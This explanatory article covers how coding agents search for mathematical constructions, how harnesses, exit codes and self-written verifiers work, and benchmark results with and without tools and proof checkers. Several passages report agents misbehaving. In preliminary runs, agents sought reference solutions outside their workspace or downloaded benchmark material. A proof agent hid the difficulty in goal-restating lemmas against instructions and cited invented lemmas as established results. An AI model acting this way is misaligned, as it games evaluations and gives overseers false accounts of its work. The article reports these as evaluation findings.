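# How coding agents search by writing and running code, and where their self-checks fail

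## How a coding agent works on a search problem

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it write programs, run them, read their output and try again. A language model, trained on a very large body of text, takes a piece of text and continues it. Programs are text, so the model can write them, but without the surrounding software it can only guess what they would print. Programmers mostly use coding agents to repair and extend existing software. Researchers also give them search problems, where the task is to find an object that meets stated conditions, often the largest or smallest such object.

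Search problems suit agents that can write and run code. A program can try millions of possibilities in the time a model takes to write out a few, and a short program can usually check whether a proposed object meets the conditions. The agent often writes this checking program itself.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls the software around the model the "agentic harness", which provides the model's tools and manages the text the model receives. The harness also holds the prompts, the limits on time and length, and the rule for handing in an answer. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka uses "agent" and "harness" more or less interchangeably, but when speaking strictly reserves "agent" for the model-driven decision loop. The difference matters most when people compare scores, because the same model can do well in one harness and badly in another. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals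 for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together.

The agent's programs usually run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents a faulty program from damaging the rest of the machine and the agent from reading files it should not. The trajectory is the full record of one run, including the model's messages, its actions and their output.

### A search problem small enough to do by hand

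*Coding Agents for Coding Theory* (Yeung, 2026) describes a project that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to study sets of words over a four-letter alphabet. The letters 0, 1, 2 and 3 can stand for the four bases of DNA, and the words for the short "barcodes" that label DNA samples. Copying errors can insert, delete or substitute a letter, so the project measures how far apart two words are by their edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. If every two words in a set are at least three edits apart, a word with a single error is one edit from its original and at least two from every other word, so a reader can still identify the original. The search problem is to find the largest such set for a given word length.

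There are 64 words of length 3 over a four-letter alphabet. If the minimum edit distance is 3, the set 000, 111, 222, 333 is valid, because no two of its words share a letter and turning one into another means changing all three letters. No valid set is larger. Two words with the same first letter are at most two substitutions apart, so the words in a valid set must all start with different letters, and only four letters are available. This matches the exact value in the published table, which Yeung writes as E₄(3,3) = 4.

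A proposed set, or candidate, is easy to check. Four words make six pairs, so the check takes six distance calculations. Showing that no larger set exists takes either a proof or an exhaustive count. At length 3 a computer can do the count, since there are only 7,624,512 ways to pick five words out of 64. At length 6 there are 4,096 words and roughly 10¹⁶ ways to pick just five of them, and the best sets have over a hundred. At that size, a search program usually runs out of time and returns an unproven result, which is the best value it has found so far.

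The problem can also be stated as a graph, which gives the agent more tools to choose from. Each word is a point, and a line joins two points if their words are fewer than three edits apart. A valid set is then a group of points with no lines between them. Finding the largest such group is the "maximum independent set" problem, for which fast general solvers already exist. Yeung's graph for words of length 6 has 4,096 points and 392,358 lines. The agent could run an existing solver on it, write its own search, or do both.

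### One cycle, step by step

Claude Code works in a loop, according to Anthropic's documentation. A program called the harness sends the model the user's prompt, its standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a structured request to run a command or edit a file. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, and that reply is the answer.

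Anthropic's *Bash tool* explains that the model requests a command, and the application around it, called the harness, runs the command and returns the output. The model therefore learns about its own experiments only through the text that the harness returns. If the harness cuts off long output, the model doesn't see the rest unless the agent requests it.

On the length-3 problem, the agent might first write a greedy program that goes through the 64 words in order from 000 to 333 and keeps each word that is at least three edits from every word already kept. The harness runs the program and returns the four words 000, 111, 222 and 333, each on its own line, and an exit code of 0. An exit code is a number that a program passes to the operating system when it ends, and by convention 0 means that the program reported no error. If the program had contained a typing mistake, the harness would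 have returned an error message and a nonzero exit code, and the agent would have used the next turn to fix the mistake. After finding four words, the agent might write a second program that checks every set of five words and finds none that works, and then submit its answer.

In Anthropic's example, an agent repairs software in four turns. It runs the project's tests in the first turn and gets three failures, then reads the relevant files in the second. In the third, it edits one of the files and reruns the tests, which pass. The fourth turn is the closing message. A cap of two turns would have ended the run before the edit. Harder tasks take longer. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,794 runs by 2025 models on tasks in a command-line terminal. The runs contain more than 63,000 steps, or about 35 each, where a step is one piece of reasoning plus one action.

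Unlike the four-turn example, a long run can fill the model's context window, which is the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Every program and output uses some of that space. When the window is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early on. A new session starts with no conversation at all. This hardly matters for a bug repair, but in a search that runs over days, the agent can know what it tried earlier, and how hard it tried, only from a summary or notes file.

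### Three harnesses and their limits

How much an agent can do within this cycle depends heavily on the harness. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) ran the same models in two harnesses on programming tasks from finite element analysis, a method for computing how structures deform and vibrate by dividing them into small pieces. The tasks have known right answers and involve no open-ended search, but the harnesses would work the same way on search problems. Yeung's project used Claude Code, a commercial product with looser limits. In the table, a token is the unit of text that models read and write, typically a short word or part of a longer one.

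| | SimpleAgent | OpenHands | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | run Python; submit | use a terminal, edit files, browse the web, plan, delegate to subagents; finish | use a terminal, edit files, search the web, delegate to subagents |
| What carries over between commands | the conversation | the conversation and files | the conversation and files, but no environment variables |
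| Total tokens per run | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | no fixed cap; optional spending cap |
| Time per run | 2 hours | 2 hours | no fixed cap |
| Steps per run | 200 | 200 | no fixed cap; optional turn cap |
| Time per command | 120 seconds | no explicit setting | 2 minutes by default, 10 at most in the foreground |
| Output read back per command | 10,000 characters | no explicit setting | 30,000 characters by default |
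| How a run ends with an answer | submission, if the latest exit code was 0 | the agent's finish action | a reply with no tool call |

SimpleAgent, which Hamdi and colleagues wrote for their study, is the simplest of these. The model can only run Python code or submit. Each execution starts in a fresh sandbox with no internet access, which contains the permitted libraries and any helper functions the task supplies. Variables and files do not persist between executions, but the model can still see its earlier programs and their output in the conversation. The prompt asks the model to write the required function, build and run tests, and revise when a test fails. The harness rejects a submission, with a message explaining why, if the agent has not yet run anything or if its most recent execution ended with a nonzero exit code.

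These rules would constrain a real search. No program could run longer than two minutes or save its best candidate to disk for the next program to improve. The agent would have to print the candidate and paste it into the next program, which is workable for a set of a thousand six-letter words (about 7,000 characters) but impractical for anything much larger.

OpenHands, an open-source framework, gives the agent a workspace where files persist, so it can build up a program and a set of tests over many steps. The prompt tells the agent to write its final code to a particular file and then use the finish action, which does not depend on an exit code. In preliminary runs, some agents tried to find the reference solutions outside their workspace, so Hamdi and colleagues ran OpenHands inside a container that cut it off from those files. They left internet access on. Agents opened the browser tools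 in 30 of the 510 runs, and some used terminal commands to download material from the public repository of the benchmark's earlier edition. If an agent can reach the answer, its score no longer measures what the evaluators intended, so the sandbox's restrictions are part of the experimental design.

Of the 510 OpenHands runs, 83 hit a token or time limit listed in the table, compared with nine of the 510 SimpleAgent runs. Hamdi and colleagues warn that the two harnesses differ in prompts, tools and submission rules, so a difference in results cannot be attributed to any one of them.

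Claude Code works directly on the user's files and, unless the user sets a cap, keeps going until the model replies without calling a tool. According to Anthropic's tools reference, a foreground command that outlasts its time limit normally moves to the background and keeps running while the agent does something else. A background command has no time limit in a session that a person runs from a local terminal, while the usual limit in an unattended session is 30 minutes. This suits a search, where a solver may need to run for a long time. Yeung estimated that his project used about 130 core-hours on one laptop, where a core-hour is one processor core working for one hour. He did not log the number of sessions or the cost of the model, so his project cannot be compared with the two-million-token runs on a common scale.

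Instead of a submission gate, Yeung's set-up used a project instructions file, a plain text document that Claude Code loads at the start of every session. The file required two verifiers that represent the problem differently and share no code. The agent had to write the first and test it on deliberately corrupted objects before any search began. It had to reproduce published values before moving on to open cases, and re-verify every saved result in a fresh process. It also had to try methods in a set order, moving to the next one when progress stalled.

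Yeung's rules are much more thoughtful than SimpleAgent's "the last exit code must be 0", but they have weaker force because they are in an instructions file. Anthropic's guide to these files says that Claude treats them as context, not as enforced configuration. SimpleAgent enforces its rule in software, so the model cannot submit in breach of it. For anyone who needs to be certain of blocking an action, the guide recommends a hook, which is code that the harness runs before the action. A harness could also enforce Yeung's rules in software, or at least the mechanical ones, such as re-verifying in a fresh process.

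### What an exit code of 0 shows

A Python script ends with exit code 0 if it reaches its last line without an uncaught error or deliberately exits with that code. Tests are usually assertions, statements that raise an error when a condition is false. So if a script contains assertions and ends with exit code 0, normally every assertion it reached was true. A harness that requires exit code 0 also usefully filters out code that crashes.

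An exit code of 0 does not show that an answer is correct. A script with no assertions exits with 0 if it runs without crashing. So does a script that prints "test failed" and continues, or one whose assertions also hold for wrong answers. A solver can exit with 0 whether it proved its candidate optimal or ran out of time and printed the best candidate it had found, so anyone who reads only the exit code cannot tell which happened.

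In their trajectories, Hamdi and colleagues found another gap in SimpleAgent's gate. The gate checks the latest execution but does not compare the executed code with the submitted code, so an agent can test one version, change a line and submit the changed version untested.

A nonzero exit code doesn't always mean that something went wrong. The text-search command grep exits with 1 when it finds no match, which may be the result the agent was looking for. Claude Code accepts 1 as a valid result from a short list of commands, including grep and the file-comparison command diff. It treats 1 from any other command as a failure, including the comparison command cmp, which returns 1 when two files differ.

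### Who checks the candidate

The exit code shows how a program ended, but not whether the candidate is valid. A program that checks validity is a verifier, whoever wrote it. For the barcode problem, a verifier takes a list of words, computes the edit distance between every pair, and rejects the list if any distance is below 3.

A self-check is any test that the agent writes or chooses, runs and interprets before it submits. An independent evaluator is the verifier, or the set of hidden tests, that scores the final answer and that the agent does not control. The same code could serve as either, depending on who picks the test, runs it and reads the result. Yeung's two verifiers shared no code, which protects against a slip in one of them, but the agent wrote them both, so a misunderstanding of the problem could make both wrong in the same way.

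In the finite element study, the independent evaluator runs the submitted function on a fixed set of inputs and compares its output with that of a reference program that the agent never receives. Terminal-Bench, the benchmark used in the runs that Zhao and colleagues analysed, inspects only the final state of the computer and gives no credit for intermediate steps. It does this because an agent's closing message is a poor guide to the final state. Anthropic's evaluation guide gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports a booking, which counts only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

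In *PhysCodeGym* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2026), the agent's self-check is easy to distinguish from the evaluation. Agents watch a short film of a physical event, such as one ball striking another, and write a program that recreates it in the 3D software Blender. As a self-check, the agent renders preview images while it works and compares them with the film. Before submission, a tool supplied by the evaluators checks that the program follows the task's format and rules, but not whether the physics is right. After submission, the evaluators run the program again in a separate environment, and in some tasks they change the conditions. For example, they might switch off contact between the balls. If the second ball still rolls away as before, the agent scripted its motion instead of having the collision cause it. Comparing previews with the film would not reveal this, because the scripted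 version can look just like the film.

### A self-check that accepts a wrong answer

The barcode problem shows how small an error in a self-check can be. An agent might measure the distance between two words of equal length by counting the positions where they differ. This count, called the Hamming distance, is standard in coding theory and is the right measure when letters can change but never appear or disappear. The words 0123 and 1230 differ in all four positions, so they pass a test for a distance of at least 3. But deleting the 0 at the front of 0123 and inserting a 0 at the end gives 1230, so the words are only two edits apart and the pair is invalid.

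A correct verifier computes the edit distance between two words by filling in a table. Each cell holds the edit distance between the beginning of one word and the beginning of the other. Its value is the smallest of three numbers: the cell above plus 1 (a deletion), the cell to the left plus 1 (an insertion), and the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus 1 only if the last letters of the two beginnings differ.

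| | start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **0** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **1** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **2** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **3** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The answer, 2, is in the bottom right cell. The path to it starts in the top left corner and moves down one step, deleting the first 0. It then follows the diagonal of 1s as 1, 2 and 3 match, and moves right one step, inserting a 0 at the end.

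The position-counting checker never rejects a valid set, but it accepts some invalid ones. Substituting every differing letter always turns one word into another of the same length, so the edit distance can't exceed the number of differing positions. In a search for the largest set, accepting invalid sets is worse than rejecting valid ones, because the looser condition leaves room for more words and an invalid set can be mistaken for an improvement.

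Testing the checker against known answers would not reveal the wrong measure at first. The largest set has 4 words at length 3 and 16 at length 4 under either measure. (At length 4, two words that agree in their first two letters are at most two substitutions apart, so neither measure allows more than 16.) The results first differ at length 5. The true maximum there is 44, according to the published values that Yeung used as tests, but the wrong measure allows at least 64, because a classical code that corrects substitutions has 64 words of length 5 that all differ in at least three positions. An agent that stopped testing after lengths 3 and 4 would keep the faulty checker, and the inflated number would look like a discovery at a length where the true maximum is unknown.

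### One success in three, or three in three

A model's output varies from run to run even with the same task and harness, so evaluators repeat each task several times and call each attempt a trial. The overall success rate doesn't show whether the model solves some tasks consistently or many tasks only occasionally, which matters to users. Two other measures help show the difference. Pass@3 is the chance that at least one of three trials succeeds, and pass^3 is the chance that all three do.

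Hamdi and colleagues ran five trials per task. With c successes among the five, they estimate the two quantities by looking at every group of three trials that one could draw from the five, of which there are ten:

Pass@3 = 1 − C(5 − c, 3) / C(5, 3)

Pass^3 = C(c, 3) / C(5, 3)

Here C(a, 3) is the number of ways to choose three items from a, and it is zero when a is less than three. With three successes and two failures, Pass@3 is 100% because every group of three trials includes at least one success. Pass^3 is 10% because only one of the ten possible groups consists of three successes. The success rate in single trials is 60%.

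| Successes in five trials | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 10% |
| 4 | 100% | 40% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The steps in the table are large, and the figures are rough estimates for a single task. An agent with a true success rate of 60% would succeed at least once in three attempts 93.6% of the time and in all three 21.6% of the time. Hamdi and colleagues average over 17 tasks, which smooths the figures. Average Pass@3 and Pass^3 can also distinguish agents with the same success rate. An agent that succeeds in three of five trials on every task has a success rate of 60%, a Pass@3 of 100% and a Pass^3 of 10%. An agent that always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 60% on all three measures.

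Even a fairly dependable agent is much less likely to succeed when every attempt has to work. Anthropic's evaluation guide uses the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials. Over three trials, that agent has about a 42% chance of succeeding every time and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

The right measure depends on how the answers are used. Pass^3 suits an engineer who runs the agent once and uses whatever it returns. Pass@3 seems the natural measure for someone hunting for a record-sized code, who can run the agent many times, keep the best result, and needs only one success. However, Hamdi and colleagues note that Pass@3 does not measure whether the model can tell which of its attempts is correct, so the user also needs a way to choose among them. Suppose one run at length 5 returns a valid set of 44 words and another returns an invalid set of 64. A correct verifier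 keeps only the valid set, but the checker that counts differing positions passes both, and a rule that keeps the largest set then discards the valid one.

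## Benchmark scores with and without running code

In September 2026, Zhang gave three models the same 69 construction problems twice, once with a sandbox and once without, to find out what running code adds to search (*The Endless Exam*, 2026). The problems belong to fourteen families, including codes, graphs, arrangements of points and fast ways to multiply matrices. As far as Zhang knows, no one has established the best possible answer to any of them.

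One task is to build a graph with as many points as possible, where no point has more than four lines and a path of at most five lines joins any two points. The largest published such graph has 364 points, and a proof rules out more than 485. A verifier checks both limits and counts the points. Without tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote out a valid graph with 203 points.

Zhang scores each answer by its relative quality r, which compares the size a of the submitted object with the size h of a reference object:

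r = a / h if larger is better

r = h / a if smaller is better

r = 0 if the answer is invalid or missing

Astra's graph therefore scores 203/364, or 0.558. The overall score is 100 times the average of r over the 69 instances, so a model that matched every reference would score 100. The score has no upper limit because an answer can beat its reference. In 30 instances the reference is the best published construction. In the other 39 it is a baseline that Zhang generated with known constructions and short searches, and for some of these the literature already contains better constructions.

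A second verifier, with separately written mathematical checks, also accepted every answer that the first one accepted. Both verifiers rejected every deliberately broken object in Zhang's tests. However, they share the code that reads answers and expands compact descriptions. Benchmark verifiers do contain mistakes, and a mistake in this shared code could make both give wrong results.

Zhang tested Astra, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with and without tools. Without tools, a model gave one response of at most 128,000 tokens, including its reasoning. With tools, it could run code and search the web for up to two hours on four processor threads, and the evaluators scored whatever answer it had saved to a file.

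| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, no tools | 91.90 | 34.85 | 69.81 |
| Overall score, tools | 143.16 | 119.35 | 180.06 |
| Valid answers out of 69, no tools | 69 | 47 | 57 |
| Valid answers out of 69, tools | 69 | 66 | 69 |
| Mean r on the 30 published records, no tools | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mean r on the 30 published records, tools | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.985 |
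| Published records matched with tools | 29 | 23 | 23 |
| Published records beaten with tools | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baselines beaten with tools, out of 39 | 33 | 25 | 33 |

The gains come partly from improving answers that were already valid. Astra's answers were all valid without running code, and on the 45 instances where Luna gave a valid answer both with and without running code, its average r rose from 0.50 to 1.32.

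An uncapped average can depend heavily on a few instances, though. One task is to find as many strings of 64 symbols as possible, using a three-symbol alphabet, so that any three strings have some position where all three symbols appear. The baseline has 19,683 strings. Opus 5.5 submitted a set of 531,441, the most that the answer format can express, and scored 27. It scored 3 without tools, so this one instance accounts for about 35 of the 110 points that tools added to Opus's average. Opus leads Astra overall because of this instance and ten others from a single geometric family. Astra does slightly better on the remaining 58.

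### Whether running code caused the gain

Besides letting the model run code, the tool condition added web access and removed the cap on total output. Zhang did not test code without the web, so the score differences in the table can't be attributed to running code alone.

Web access probably explains much of the improvement on the published records. With tools, all three models submitted a graph with exactly 364 points for the task above, matching the record Zhang took from a public online table. The benchmark's own search program reached only 61 points in ten seconds. Another task is to colour the numbers from 1 to N with eight colours so that no colour contains two numbers and their sum. The record, N = 5,362, dates from July 2026, and all three models matched it exactly. An agent that found these objects by its own search would sometimes fall just short of the record and might occasionally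 beat it. Matching the record exactly so often looks more like retrieval, or like rebuilding a published method.

Even some of the improvements on baselines come from published work. In one coding-theory task, Zhang's baseline multiplies several small codes together, one of which has 107 words. The literature contains a 108-word replacement for that code. Astra and Opus both scored 1.009, which is 108/107, and Zhang attributes the improvement to the published replacement.

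Running code has a stronger claim in the geometric family, the Heilbronn problems. Here the task is to place a number of points in a square or triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Zhang's search program, which involves no language model, roughly doubled its results when it ran for ten minutes instead of ten seconds. With tools, the three models averaged between 2.1 and 2.9 times the baseline. Plain computing time could account for much of that, and a model that cannot run code has no access to it. (An online archive of good Heilbronn arrangements also exists, so retrieval remains possible.)

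Removing the output cap probably did little for the runs with tools. Astra averaged about 6,500 output tokens per instance, Luna about 12,600, and Opus at least 24,700, all far below the 128,000-token cap. The cap may have hurt the runs without tools. The score of Claude Fable 5.1, which Zhang tested only without tools, fell from 71.90 to 43.73 when its reasoning effort went from medium to high, because 32 of its 69 responses reached the cap. A model without tools also has to write out every item in a long list of points or strings, which a program can write straight to a file.

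Zhang ran each instance once per configuration, so the reported confidence intervals reflect variation between instances but not between repeated runs. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall gain, since Astra and Opus each improved on 62 instances and did worse on none. The ranking of the three models is much less certain. The two-hour runs also provide little evidence about what longer searches can do, and Yeung's five-week project did beat published records.

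### Code without the web

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison because its sandbox has no network access. It tested twelve models available in April 2026 on 329 problems of 39 types, such as colouring a graph, scheduling golfers into groups and arranging queens on a chessboard. For each problem, the model must either give a solution or state that none exists.

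A program generates the problems. It picks a type and a size, then translates the problem into the input language of a constraint solver, which either finds values that satisfy every rule or proves that none exist. The program discards any problem that takes the solver more than an hour and writes out the rest in ordinary language for the model. Pati and colleagues kept a problem only if at least one of six leading models failed it.

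To check a proposed solution, the evaluators add its values to the original rules and run the solver again. They compare a claim that no solution exists with the solver's own result. Since 101 of the 329 problems have no solution, a model that always output "no solution" would score 30.7%.

For the tool condition, Pati and colleagues gave the models a Python sandbox with general-purpose solvers installed. Average accuracy across the six leading models rose by 28 points, from about 44% to 72%. Across all twelve models, the average gain was about 20 points, calculated from the published scores. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most, going from 18.5% to 70.5%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from 66.9% to 80.9%. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 39.5% to 36.5%. On an easier set of 266 problems, the six leading models gained only about 8 points on average, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro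 lost 11.

Without tools, Sonnet judged correctly whether a solution existed in 72% of cases, but it submitted 175 solutions that broke at least one rule. With tools, it submitted 70 such solutions. Sonnet ran without extended reasoning, so the solvers were probably doing work that other models could partly do in text.

Claude Opus 4.7's gain, from 42.6% to 77.5%, is harder to interpret. Without tools, 128 of its 329 runs failed because they hit the length limit, while only four did with tools. Some of its improvement therefore came from reaching an answer before hitting the limit. This is a benefit of delegating work to a program, but a higher limit might have achieved some of it without code. With tools, GPT-5.5's average cost per problem also fell, from 28 cents to 15.

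### How much the tool budget matters

The harness in *MathConstraint* allows eight rounds of tool use. To estimate the effect of allowing fewer rounds, Pati and colleagues went through the logs and counted a success only if the agent had reached its accepted answer within a given number of rounds.

| Accuracy within | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
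| 1 round | 19.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| 2 rounds | 41.0% | 30.4% | 6.1% | 31.9% |
| 4 rounds | 63.2% | 59.3% | 33.7% | 31.9% |
| 8 rounds | 80.9% | 77.5% | 70.5% | 31.9% |

Cutting the limit from eight rounds to four lowers Sonnet's score by 37 points, the largest drop of any model. Llama's score does not drop, but at 31.9% it is barely above the score from always answering that no solution exists.

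Pati and colleagues got these results by cutting off existing records after four rounds, and the agents had not been working under that limit. An agent told it had four rounds might skip its early exploration and go straight to a solver, so 37 points is more likely to overestimate the loss than to underestimate it. Still, most of Sonnet's successes took more than four rounds of writing, running and correcting programs, and a benchmark that allowed only four would have put it well below where it finished.

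### When a numerical match is the only check

A solver can settle every problem in *MathConstraint*, but many open problems in mathematics have no such solver. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems that uses three kinds of automatic check instead. The model has to write a Python function that returns its answer. If the task is to beat a published record or find an object nobody has found before, a program checks the object directly. If the task is to find an exact formula for a constant, the harness compares the formula's value with a precise numerical reference, to as many as 20 digits.

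Most leading models score under 10% on the benchmark. It includes a few problems with known answers for calibration, so not every correct solution is a discovery. Wang and colleagues do report six new results, three each from GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, that answer open questions or improve on published work. The score of zero out of 30 in *The Endless Exam* is therefore probably not a general limit on what models can do.

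A formula that matches 20 digits may still be wrong. A model could also fit an expression to the number, so the prompt shows at most five significant figures of it, and a language model screens answers for hard-coded constants and other forbidden steps. If a formula passes these checks, Wang and colleagues treat it as a conjecture that still needs a proof.

### Search with a proof checker

An agent can avoid this doubt by searching for the proof itself. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions and proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. The agent can write the placeholder "sorry" for a missing step so that the rest compiles, but it must replace every placeholder to finish the proof. It writes part of a proof, runs the checker, reads the errors and revises, much as it would when fixing software.

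In May 2026, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared a basic and a fuller version of this loop in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. In the basic version, several copies of the agent work independently. When a copy ends an episode without a proof, it adds a comment to its file on what it learned and starts the next episode from that file. In the fuller version, the copies share a pool of partial proofs. A cheaper model ranks these for plausibility, clarity and novelty to guide which ones the agents develop further. The agents can also send individual gaps in a proof to AlphaProof, a specialised theorem prover.

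The fuller agent attempted 353 formal statements drawn from the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems and resolved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the basic agent on those nine, and it solved them all, though at a higher cost on the harder ones. This is good evidence that the nine problems didn't require the extra machinery. We can't tell from it how the two agents compare overall, because nobody ran the basic agent on the 344 statements that the fuller agent failed to resolve.

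Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran the fuller agent on 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, and it proved 44. In a later study, *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same conjectures to a simple agent with a command line, a text editor and a tool that reported its remaining budget. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the model and a limit of $50 per conjecture, it resolved 147. The cost per success was about $10 in both studies.

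Agent design doesn't explain the whole difference, since Opus 4.8 came out three months after the main model in the DeepMind agent. People also checked the 44 proved conjectures for errors in translation into Lean, while Adamczewski used the translations without further review. However, he also tested different agent designs with the same model on a random subset of 100 conjectures. Adding subagents, persistent memory and a to-do list made no difference to accuracy, and neither did access to 476,000 mathematics papers. By contrast, web access probably mattered in *The Endless Exam*. A likely reason is that an open conjecture has no published answer to copy.

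The share of conjectures resolved rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau by $200.

Many of these conjectures had probably received little attention from mathematicians. To test harder ones, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 conjectures for *FrontierMath Erdős*. All were open in August 2026, and resolving any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems. The two also found that the nine statements in the DeepMind study came from seven numbered problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four. Other statements were variants or parts of a problem.

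Each of five models had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two (3%), at a cost of $218 for one and $247 for the other. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved none.

Astra could spend more than the evaluators intended. OpenAI had not yet published its prices, so the harness calculated costs using an older model's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that ran to the limit actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by removing a third success that had cost $405. However, the agent had used the wrong figures to manage its spending, and might have worked differently with the right ones.

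Further attempts with Astra used larger budgets and different agent settings. Across these attempts and the original run, Astra resolved five conjectures at least once.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every attempt at #74 succeeded, but a single attempt at #548 would most likely have failed. Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, all unsuccessful. The whole effort cost over $220,000.

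Progress since then has been quick. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. That total includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and many came from the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. It is not comparable with Astra's 3%, because the solvers did not share a budget or a rule about the number of attempts.

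These proof studies show that a fairly simple loop can solve open problems when the agent can reliably tell whether it has finished. They do not measure how much running code adds, because none of them includes a run without the checker.

### What a reader cannot learn from a score

An agent can score 1 on the 364-point graph by downloading the graph, rebuilding it from a paper or trying a thousand constructions of its own. The score doesn't show which method the agent used or whether it had good evidence for its answer. In one of Zhang's runs, Opus 5.5 reached the two-hour limit with an answer that equalled the record already in its file. It received full marks, as it would have if it had recognised the record and stopped.

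In 44 cases in *MathConstraint*, GPT-5.5 with tools correctly judged that a solution existed but gave an invalid one. A short program could have caught most or all of these errors. The agent may have skipped the check, written a faulty one or run out of rounds. In 88 of its 329 runs, including at least two of those 44, it never formally submitted an answer, so the harness took one from its last message. That answer was correct in 67 of the 88 runs.

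Tsoukalas and colleagues read the best partial proofs from a sample of their agent's failures. The agent had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the goal in slightly different words, even when the prompt told it not to. In other cases it relied on invented lemmas that it described as established results from the literature. Lean did not accept any of these as finished proofs, because each still contained a "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. A coding agent that writes its own verifier lacks this protection unless the harness provides it.

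## Experiments on how agents choose what to try next

On the barcode problem, an agent looking for an answer at length 6 could guess, for example by extending the pattern in the sizes of the largest sets for lengths 3, 4 and 5 (4, 16 and 44 words). It could tune parameters by giving the same search program more time or more restarts. Or it could make a structural change, which means replacing the method or the way the program represents the problem. It might switch from a word-by-word program to a graph solver, or search only for sets with a particular symmetry, which leaves far fewer possibilities.

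Guesswork here means choosing a value without running anything to test it. Parameter tuning takes little work and seldom breaks a program, but if a method can't reach the best sets, no parameter values will help. Structural changes take more code and fail more often. A systematic search would use the results so far to decide when to refine a method and when to replace it. Agents respond to their results, but most of the experiments suggest they stay close to whatever has worked best.

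### What agents use code for

*Code2Math* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sorted 646 Python calls by their main purpose. The calls come from 100 runs in which a Gemini model took an existing mathematics problem and tried to invent a harder one and its solution.

| Purpose of the call | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and edge cases | 221 | 34.2% |
| Searching for a construction | 154 | 23.8% |
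| Ruling out ideas by counterexample | 67 | 10.4% |
| Parameter search | 59 | 9.1% |
| Looking for patterns | 42 | 6.5% |
| Solvers, graph algorithms, dynamic programming | 40 | 6.2% |
| Numerical experiments | 32 | 5.0% |
| Symbolic derivation | 31 | 4.8% |

Checking is the most common single purpose, at about a third of the calls. Searching for constructions, ruling out ideas and parameter search together make up 43.3%, so the agents used code more for finding and discarding ideas than for checking them. ("Parameter search" in the table means looking for a constant or threshold that makes a new problem work, which is different from tuning a search program.)

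We can't tell from these counts whether the agents searched systematically, because a one-second call counts as much as a one-minute call and the order of the calls is missing. An agent that is inventing a problem, unlike one with a fixed problem, can also change the problem when a search finds nothing.

### Eleven attempts at one problem

Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, wrote a problem for Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems managed by the research group Epoch AI. The problem asks for the exact value of a sum over a family of algebraic objects. According to an interview in Science in Poland, the organisers wanted the answer to be a very large number so that a model couldn't arrive at it by accident.

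*Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* is Naskręcki's analysis of eleven attempts at this problem, produced with the help of Claude Code. It is undated and does not name the model, which was almost certainly OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes ten additional runs of that model at its "xhigh" setting, one of which solved Naskręcki's problem, and NDTV reports one success in 11 attempts. The runs must predate 12 June 2026, because Epoch AI's post counts 48 problems in Tier 4 and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) says seven were removed on that date.

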